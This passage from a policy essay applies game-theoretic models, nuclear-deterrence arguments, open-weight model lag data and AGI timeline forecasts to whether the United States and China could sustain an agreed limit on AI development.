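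Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) how a state might gain and keep such a lead. Suppose it built an AI that did world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then ran 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A three-month head start would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. They think the first mover's advantage could last for years, or indefinitely.

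Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance. Sensors might reveal submarines in a "transparent ocean", AI might locate every mobile missile launcher, or missile defences might stop whatever survived a first strike. Subnuclear dominance requires only the first three steps, so it is more likely than a monopoly but brings a smaller W. They present these weapons as possibilities and don't estimate their probabilities.

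### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, whose bargaining model was described earlier, doubts that any state could complete the fourth step. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, begins by noting that nuclear weapons made it possible for a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not noticeably helped it make Kim Jong Un stop building his.

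Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, in which size and strength decided the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that was far behind in AI could still outbid a leader that cared less about the issue in dispute.

To escape this situation, the leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If the victim has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance that none survives is only 37%. To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance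 against each weapon, and without realistic tests it could not tell whether its chance was 99% or 99.95%.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can deploy many decoys, and Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that picking out the real targets may be computationally intractable for any machine. A general who privately tossed a coin to choose between attack plans would be unpredictable even to a superintelligence. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior and China could use Qinghai Lake.

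A state trying to build a perfect missile defence would face similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and a rival could instead deliver nuclear weapons by undersea drone or smuggle them into cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

A single flaw might let a cyberattack disable many weapons at once, so the attacker would not have to destroy them one by one. Fearon replies that disabled command systems would recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States could also isolate their command systems more strictly from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes.

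He is less definite about smaller changes. AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and restoring deterrence would take time and create new dangers. He thinks a planned attack is unlikely even then, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

### What nuclear weapons do not protect

A nuclear threat is credible against an invasion but much less so against sabotage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that cyberattacks, tampering and assassinations might remain covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. A state with better hackers could quietly corrupt its rival's training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that such runs are unpredictable even without interference. The victim might therefore blame the failure on bad luck, and the leader could prolong its lead without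 threatening any cities. Fearon argues that a nuclear state can resist coercion on vital matters by raising the risk of war, but a long series of small losses might never include one worth that risk.

Subversion is harder to assess. Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and admits he is "not sure what could be done in that case". He thinks it fanciful that an AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wants, and expects AI propaganda to spread distrust and division instead. That could badly weaken a rival but would not put the attacker in control.

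Fearon argues that economic dominance no longer enables a state to conquer a nuclear-armed one. This is a good reason to expect a smaller W, but W includes more than conquest. North Korea is safe from invasion, yet neither the United States nor China would want to be in its position. A state whose AI dominated the world economy could set technical standards, attract allies and pressure countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon also accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

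Suppose retaliation always prevents a strategic monopoly, but a state that completes the first three steps gains a lesser dominance worth 6 a round instead of 10. With a 70% chance at each step, it succeeds 34% of the time. Restraint is now possible, but only if δ is at least 0.88. So even if Fearon is entirely right about nuclear weapons, an AI limit could still require very patient governments.

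### How long do leads last now?

Public evidence about AI leads comes mostly from comparing closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight ones are Chinese, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a closed model first matched it on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January at four months.

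In cybersecurity, where a lead might be especially useful against a rival, the gap is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, against earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160, which places it between closed models released in March and April, and by October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

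One such lead has already ended. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. The company restricted access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that five months later GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and anyone could download it. Five months was still long enough to make considerable use of the lead, and a government could have used that time to attack.

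A state's real lead might be larger than these gaps for several reasons. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Countries also differ in how many copies of a model they can run. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

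There are other reasons to think the lead is smaller. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro online from 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before Moonshot released its weights. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. And a lead that consists mostly of a model's weights could disappear suddenly if a spy copied them.

These figures describe a race in which both sides are advancing. Under an AI limit, the victim of a secret breach would make no progress until it noticed. If the United States started three months ahead and cheated undetected for nine months at the normal pace, its lead would grow to a year. If China started three months behind and did the same, it would end up six months ahead.

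Whether a six-month lead would be decisive depends on what the leader could do with it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment offers the chance of absolute hegemony. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to make the weapons. But if automated research sped up progress tenfold, six months would bring as much progress as five years at the old pace. Mazarr's argument is stronger for physical weapons than for cyberattacks, which need little more than software and computers.

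### What faster detection changes

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate how high a cheater's odds of success can be before an agreement fails. They propose attaching a tamper-resistant security processor to every powerful AI chip. The processor could let other countries verify what the chip had done, or it could block forbidden uses directly.

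Their model has two players and four quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| U(C) | Value of continued cooperation | 1 |
| U(W) | Value of winning the AI race | 1.5 |
| P(doom) | Chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both | 0.1 |
| P(W∣D) | Chance that the first to cheat wins the race that follows | Depends on detection |

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cooperation is stable if cheating is worth less than 1:

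U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W∣D) < 1

With the values in the example, the cheater's chance of winning has to stay below 0.74. If inspectors detect a breach almost at once, the two sides race from nearly equal positions, P(W∣D) is about 0.5 and cheating is worth only 0.68. If slow detection raises P(W∣D) to 0.9, cheating is worth 1.22 and the agreement fails. (The inequality also implies that cooperation is stable at any odds once P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is 33% here. The paper gives this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from its own formula.)

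P(W∣D) differs from q because it also includes the chance of winning the race after the other side has responded. If that race is even, P(W∣D) equals q + (1−q)/2, so a limit of 0.74 corresponds to a q of 48%. That is more than double the earlier cut-off of 22%, mainly because winning is worth only 1.5 times as much as cooperation here, compared with 3.3 times in the earlier example. If U(W) were 3, cheating would be worth 1.35 even with instant detection.

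Fast detection can therefore protect this agreement only if winning is worth less than about 2.2 times as much as cooperation. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning, U(W), at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared little about gaining more than it already had would put it near 1, while one that valued every extra unit of territory and resources equally would put it between 2 and 10. Aarne and Petrie's conclusion depends at least as much on the two governments' ambitions as on the quality of the inspectors.

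Larger secret projects are easier for inspectors to detect. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 devices compromised in the factory, and a 99% chance of exposing a batch of 5,000.

Blocking forbidden uses of AI chips, rather than only detecting them, can make a successful breach more valuable. Under an agreement that relies on detection, each country can redirect its chips as soon as it discovers cheating, although the race that follows may be very dangerous. If the chips themselves block forbidden uses and one country finds a way around the block, its rival's chips remain restricted. A software flaw that unlocked large numbers of chips at once could give the cheater a massive lead.

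### Making a lead less decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a moratorium would be ineffective without verification, and that states would break treaties without the threat of force. They would rely instead on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage could range from covert tampering to missile strikes on data centres. A credible threat of sabotage would make a state less likely to keep a lead long enough to use it.

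Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold for attacking, so each side would watch the other for ambiguous signs, ready to strike. In the repeated game, the policy might lower q but raise h, the chance that the relationship ends.

Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would monitor them closely. Each would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, disperse and harden its data centres, and preserve many ways to retaliate. These measures would make a lead shorter, less useful and harder to hide.

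The two proposals conflict over data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify them, so that a bid for dominance remains easy to stop, while Mazarr wants to make them hard to destroy. Fortification would protect a state that broke the limit as well as one that kept it. Mazarr's advice to keep investing also fits poorly with a strict cap on development. It suits a limit on how states use AI, or a cap that lets both sides keep the staff and chips they would need to restart quickly.

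Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. Washington could therefore start on it without Beijing's consent, and if the two governments later agreed on a limit, breaking it would bring less advantage.

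Protecting nuclear forces addresses the final step, but some ways of protecting them are safer than others. Decoys and better-hidden submarines reduce the chance of a successful first strike without creating a new threat. Bombs hidden in a rival's cities would also reduce that chance, but their discovery could cause a crisis that ended all cooperation. Missile defence makes a first strike more likely to succeed, because it improves its owner's chance of escaping retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and a similar agreement could make an AI limit easier to keep.

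Sharing the benefits of AI can make restraint more attractive. According to the introduction to the collection on the AGI race, Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to persuade a rival not to attack. Suppose joint medical research and access to each other's AI services raised R from 3 to 4 without changing the other payoffs. The cut-off for q would rise from 22% to 33%, and at a q of 24%, restraint would become possible with a δ of only 0.54. The partners would have to choose carefully what they share, because technology that helped a laggard catch up could also improve its chances of breaking out.

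A promise to share after winning is less reliable. In the RAND race model, raising the payoff for coming second from 20 to 60 would halve the gap between first and second place, and restraint would hold with AGI 3.8 rounds away instead of 4.7. But a state that had won a decisive advantage could keep everything. Sharing that starts before anyone has won largely avoids this commitment problem.

The side that is behind may have to offer the most. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would value racing at 1.08, so it would refuse an equal agreement worth 1. The laggard could expect only 0.27 from racing. If the laggard made concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.1, both would do better by signing.

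## Can fear of a shared disaster replace a long horizon?

A state that wins a race to superintelligence may not survive to benefit from it if the system escapes its control or the race starts a war. A government that fears this may hold back even if it cares little about the future, because the danger reduces what it can expect to gain by cheating now.

### What a shared loss does to the threshold

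Suppose that racing, by either state or both, costs each of them an expected loss of c per round, much like the shared cost c in the RAND model. T becomes 5 − c, P becomes 1 − c and S becomes −c, while R stays at 3. The threshold for grim trigger is then:

δ* = (T−R)/(T−P) = (2−c)/4

At c = 1, a δ of 0.25 is enough. At c = 2, a state that cheats while the other complies does no better than under mutual restraint, so neither state needs the threat of future punishment to keep the limit.

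Racing remains the better response to a rival that races, however large c is, because the disaster then threatens both states anyway and racing brings 1 − c where restraint brings −c. Above c = 2, mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria of a single round. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to cooperate only if the other does. In a single round, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is at least 1/(c−1).

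| Shared loss c | Payoff from cheating alone | What restraint requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | δ of at least 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | δ of at least 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | Certainty that the rival will hold back |
| 3 | 2 | A 50% chance that it will |
| 5 | 0 | A 25% chance |
| 11 | −6 | A 10% chance |

Fear of a shared disaster can replace patience, but a state that doubts its rival still needs some evidence of what the rival is doing.

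### How dangerous does racing have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a disaster must be for a state to do better by keeping a mutual pause than by building superintelligence alone. If neither side builds it, neither gains or loses anything. A side that builds it alone gains W if it controls the system. If it fails to control the system, which happens with probability d, both sides suffer a harm H. Building alone is therefore worth (1−d)W − dH, so the pause is better once d exceeds W/(W+H).

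If disaster is as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", which is true only in the first case. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses while both sides pause, but it does affect how much a state risks by trusting its rival.

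In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reader objected that winning might be as good as disaster would be bad. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing, for example, could believe that a slow approach would mean dying before the cure arrived. The author doubted that government leaders currently think this way, though heads of AI companies might.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing implies a large H. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power's armed forces, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that strong would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. Without effective secrecy, spies could steal the technology and erase the lead, but effective secrecy would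 give the rival more reason to attack.

Their example shows why a state might race despite all this. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it waits. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would wait if inspectors could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, even if they couldn't rule one out.

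Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could manage this because such a project would need enormous data centres and be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make it harder. They also assume that states care most about survival and do not seek supremacy for its own sake. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly in a country's own interest. A president who believes that "whoever wins with AI wins" sees the payoffs differently.

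### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sorts the possible combinations of the frontrunner's and laggard's incentives into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause whatever the other does. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, and the harm is measured against a safe victory worth 1. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is moderate, both race when they put the harm below 0.76. Between 0.76 and 2.16 they are in the Trust world, and above 2.16 each pauses whatever the other does. Halving the uncertainty raises the lower threshold to 1.59, because racing offers a more reliable advantage when states are more certain what it takes to win.

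At the same 15% risk, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* would require a disaster 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. The figures differ because the essay and the moratorium model define a pause differently. In the essay, a state that pauses gives up superintelligence, and a state that builds alone is sure to be first. In the moratorium model, states that "pause" still advance with maximum safety, and one of them eventually wins. The model's lower figure is therefore a stronger argument for a slow, careful approach to superintelligence than for a permanent ban.

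Subversion appears when one state is well ahead. If the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning an even contest, it pauses once it puts the harm at 0.27, even if the laggard is racing, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard keeps racing against a paused frontrunner until it puts the harm at 1.81, so between those values fear restrains only the frontrunner.

### Moving no faster than safety

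In these games, a state chooses once between racing and holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two AI firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot strike while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. If a firm pauses above the threshold, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

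Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. The firms can either race or "pace", which means moving along the threshold at speed g.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β), but they face this hazard. Mutual pacing is therefore better for both if λ is at least (1−g)(α−β). A firm that holds back while its rival races gives up more growth, (1−g)α, because its restraint doesn't slow the rival. A leading firm gains by holding back alone only if λ exceeds (1−g)α.

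| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1−g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If one unit of the model's time is ten years, full-speed progress adds 20% a year to a firm's profits, and its rival's progress takes away 10%. The cutoffs become 0.05 and 0.1 a year, or roughly a 5% and a 10% chance of disaster each year. If safety research moved at 80% of full development speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to about 2% and 4%. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because pacing then gives up less progress.

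In the middle region, a firm cannot bring about mutual pacing just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh calculated what happens if a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing. The leader avoids some danger for a while but loses its lead, and ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

### Why patience still matters

Fear of a shared disaster can replace a long horizon when the hazard is constant. The danger then begins as soon as the firms cross the threshold, so even an impatient firm takes it fully into account. This is why the discount rate does not appear in either cutoff.

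But if the hazard rises as the firms move further beyond the threshold, the benefits of racing come first and most of the danger comes later. Fudenberg and Koh model this with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising one. A patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years, so its effective hazard is higher.

Suppose the annual hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.032 with each year of racing. With the same growth rates, the model gives:

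| Discount rate per year | Effective hazard per year | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 | Racing only |
| 30% | 0.09 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 0.11 | Pacing only |

The technology is equally dangerous in all three rows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma partly because it treats domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a future one. If governments see the two dangers this way, a short horizon weakens their fear of disaster as well as their fear of losing future cooperation.

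The same paper puts concern about relative power at the centre of its model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that concern has a less obvious effect. If the rival's progress took away 18% a year instead of 10%, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 1%, because two firms that race together mostly cancel out each other's gains. The upper cutoff would stay at 10%. Intense rivalry therefore makes mutual restraint more attractive without giving either side a reason to restrain itself first.

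### How long can a breach stay hidden?

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm can then race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is always below the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing only if the period of secrecy is no longer than a certain maximum.

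With a constant hazard, the growth rates above and a discount rate of 30% a year, their formula gives a maximum tolerable lag of about ten months when the hazard is 0.06 a year, 2.7 years when it is 0.075, and six years when it is 0.09. Above 0.1, any lag is tolerable. A lower discount rate raises the maximum lag but leaves the cutoffs unchanged. At a discount rate of 20%, the maximum for a hazard of 0.075 rises from 2.7 years to 4.3.

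These limits are probably too generous for states. In the model, a developer earns nothing from a secret system until deploying it, but a government could use one for espionage or weapons research while its rival still thought the limit was holding. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking firms and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China. However, a state would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which favours restraint.

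### When more transparency makes things worse

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that a firm that stops can never restart, and that only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, competition advances the technology only to a definite point, where a firm that stops knows its rival will then prefer to stop too.

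They then suppose that news of a stop arrives late, and that each firm suspects its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, rational firms can stop together at an agreed time, though racing for ever is also an equilibrium. With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise keep racing, and the chance that two rational firms race for ever shrinks as trust grows.

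Faster news can destroy an agreement to stop together, because a firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by racing until it knows. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. In the paper's example, a firm that sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational will still stop at the agreed moment if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than 0.56 units, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will follow so soon.

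The 8% figure comes from an example that assumes an extremely dangerous technology, so it doesn't show how little trust the United States and China need. The mechanism is more useful than the figure because modestly better monitoring could encourage each government to wait for proof that the other had stopped. But an AI cap differs from this model because either state could resume development. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of resuming could support an earlier stop, as it does in the repeated game.

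Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after development stops, for instance because existing systems could still escape control. Stopping then prevents only further increases in risk, so a high but steady risk gives a state no reason to stop. Suppose a state discounts at 5% a year, and each further year of development permanently adds one percentage point to the annual hazard. If there is no risk yet, the state stops once a year's progress raises its payoff by less than 20%. If it already faces a 5% annual hazard, that threshold falls to 10%. They call this having "nothing left to lose". A government convinced that disaster is likely whatever it does may therefore be harder to restrain than one that thinks the world is still safe.

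### Does the danger cancel out?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion about races already under way. A state suffers the same loss from a disaster whether it or its rival deploys the dangerous system, so that loss doesn't affect its decision about whether to go first. This holds however patient the states are. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse potential disaster enlarges this region instead of deterring the race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* places Washington and Beijing there already, because both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

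The same cancellation occurs in the simple payoffs at the start of this section. If the rival races, a state compares 1 − c with −c, so c makes no difference. If the rival holds back, the state compares 5 − c with 3, so c can decide the choice. *Strategic Preemption* acknowledges that it treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, while Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins. The result in *Strategic Preemption* is therefore a strong reason to agree on a limit early and to make compliance visible, so that neither state has to assume the other is racing.

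The paper's remedies are to hold developers liable for disasters and to share the winner's prize. Liability is hard to impose on a superpower. Prize-sharing lowers T, but a promise to share after winning is subject to the commitment problem described earlier.

The cancellation also fails if a second racer adds to the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines two parties deciding whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Depending on how high the risk is and whether the two sides' risks add up, they may face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, or going ahead may be a bad idea even for a party acting alone. If the risks add up, a state can make itself safer by holding back even while its rival races.

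### What if only one state is afraid?

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and they may perceive it differently. Suppose Washington puts c at 3 and Beijing puts it at 0. In a single round, Beijing gets 5 for cheating and 3 for restraint, so it races. Washington expects this and races too, although it would keep a limit with a rival that shared its fear. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges in its last footnote that a player whose estimate of the danger falls below the threshold is still in a prisoner's dilemma. To a worried rival, such a player looks just like the "crazy" type in *Racing to Ruin*.

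In repeated play, Beijing would still keep the limit if its discount factor δ were at least 0.5 and it expected Washington to answer a breach by racing. Washington would need no patience, because it already fears the disaster. Fear can therefore replace a long horizon only for the state that feels it, and a sceptical state must still be patient enough to value future cooperation.

This works only if Washington's threat to race is credible, and too much fear can make it less so. Suppose Washington believes that each racing state adds its own loss of 2.5. If Beijing races, Washington gets −2.5 by holding back and −4 by racing too, so it holds back. Beijing can then cheat without fear of a race, however patient it is. This is another way to end up in the Subversion world, and Washington would have to rely on other penalties, such as trade sanctions or chip controls.

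A sceptical government may also need little convincing. If it thinks disaster would be 99 times as bad as victory would be good, a 2% estimate of the risk of losing control already puts it above the threshold. A government that dismisses that risk altogether may still worry that a rival would bomb its data centres, the first of Katzke and Futerman's dangers.

Beliefs can also change. As evidence that they are, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks; the AI safety institutes founded soon afterwards; and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so concern among experts and the public does not reliably produce lasting government policy.

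Even people who agree that AI is dangerous may not fear the same thing. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be reasonable to let AI improve itself. Its members were all sceptical of going ahead, but their conditions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that they were imagining different scenarios. Two governments could likewise both endorse "safety" but disagree about which training runs were dangerous enough to stop.

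Growing concern about AI could also raise the perceived prize, as Aschenbrenner argued. Restraint therefore becomes easier only if H rises faster than W. A system escaping its developers' control would probably raise H faster, while a breakthrough in weapons design might do the opposite. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that even a serious accident would not slow a race already under way, because the winner would still take everything.

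## Do short AI timelines shorten national horizons?

How much a government has to lose by breaking an agreed limit on AI depends partly on how soon it expects AGI. A government that expects AGI in 2050 could lose decades of cooperation, while one that expects it next year has little future cooperation to lose. Public forecasts span almost that whole range.

### Turning a forecast into a hazard rate

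With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of getting through N years without AGI is e^(−hN). A forecaster who gives AGI an even chance of arriving within N years sets that at one half, so:

h = ln 2/N ≈ 0.69/N

An even chance of an event within two years means a constant hazard of about 0.35 a year, and an even chance within 20 years means about 0.035. For a probability P within N years, the hazard is h = −ln(1−P)/N.

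Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" by the same date. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

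The Forecasting Research Institute found much longer timelines when it surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Hazard per year | Longest tolerable lag |
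|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 65% before 2028 | 0.95 | 8 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | 0.38–0.92 | 9–19 months |
| Hassabis | Two to three years | 0.23–0.35 | 21–30 months |
| Institute's superforecasters | Median 2047 | 0.03 | 8 years |
| Institute's experts | Median 2050 | 0.03 | 9 years |

Hassabis gave no probability, so the table treats each end of his range as the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. The last column applies the earlier limit on the response lag, with the usual payoffs and impatience of 5% a year. It assumes that the milestone ends the relationship without favouring either state.

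Short timelines weaken restraint much more if the first state to reach AGI wins a prize. In the RAND example, where coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, restraint is sustainable with a lag of up to about 18 years at a hazard of 0.03, but only two and a half months at a hazard of 0.6. A twentyfold rise in the hazard shortens the tolerable lag about 85-fold because, when AGI is nearer, a state has fewer years of ordinary returns to lose, while the prize stays the same size.

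### Why the forecasts are so far apart

The highest hazard in the table is about 30 times the lowest, partly because the forecasters are predicting different milestones. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A system could pass many tests of reasoning years before it could do every office job at that cost. The panel's medians are also conditional on the milestone coming this century, so dropping that condition would lower the hazards further.

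Lifland and colleagues also forecast an earlier milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them expect this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. This date may matter more for an AI limit, since a state whose AI did all its research could start to pull away from its rival well before AI had automated the rest of the economy.

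Some forecasts don't define the event they predict. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report* (2026), by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI. Nobody can convert such a forecast into the hazard of any particular event.

Forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress, so definitions do not explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even under its most aggressive assumptions. Several simpler extrapolations also put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in 2027, but one pointed to mid-2028, and the group could not determine why its model had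 been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about six months before METR's estimate appeared.

Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that anything those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast were delayed by the same factor, AGI could be up to nine years away, which implies a hazard of about 0.08. That is still more than twice the panel's figure, although 18 months of results are a weak guide to a milestone that may be decades away.

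### From a milestone to the end of the game

A state could reach any of these milestones without gaining a decisive advantage. The hazard that matters for restraint is therefore the hazard of the milestone multiplied by the chance that its arrival would leave one side unable to retaliate. If Beijing accepted a hazard of 0.6 but shared Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power, and put that chance at one in ten, the hazard of an ending would be 0.06 a year. The tolerable lag would rise from 13 months to more than six years.

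Assuming a constant hazard can also mislead. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks economies and armies will then need more than a few years to absorb it. On that view, the hazard is close to zero today and rises later, so states would find a limit easiest to keep at the start.

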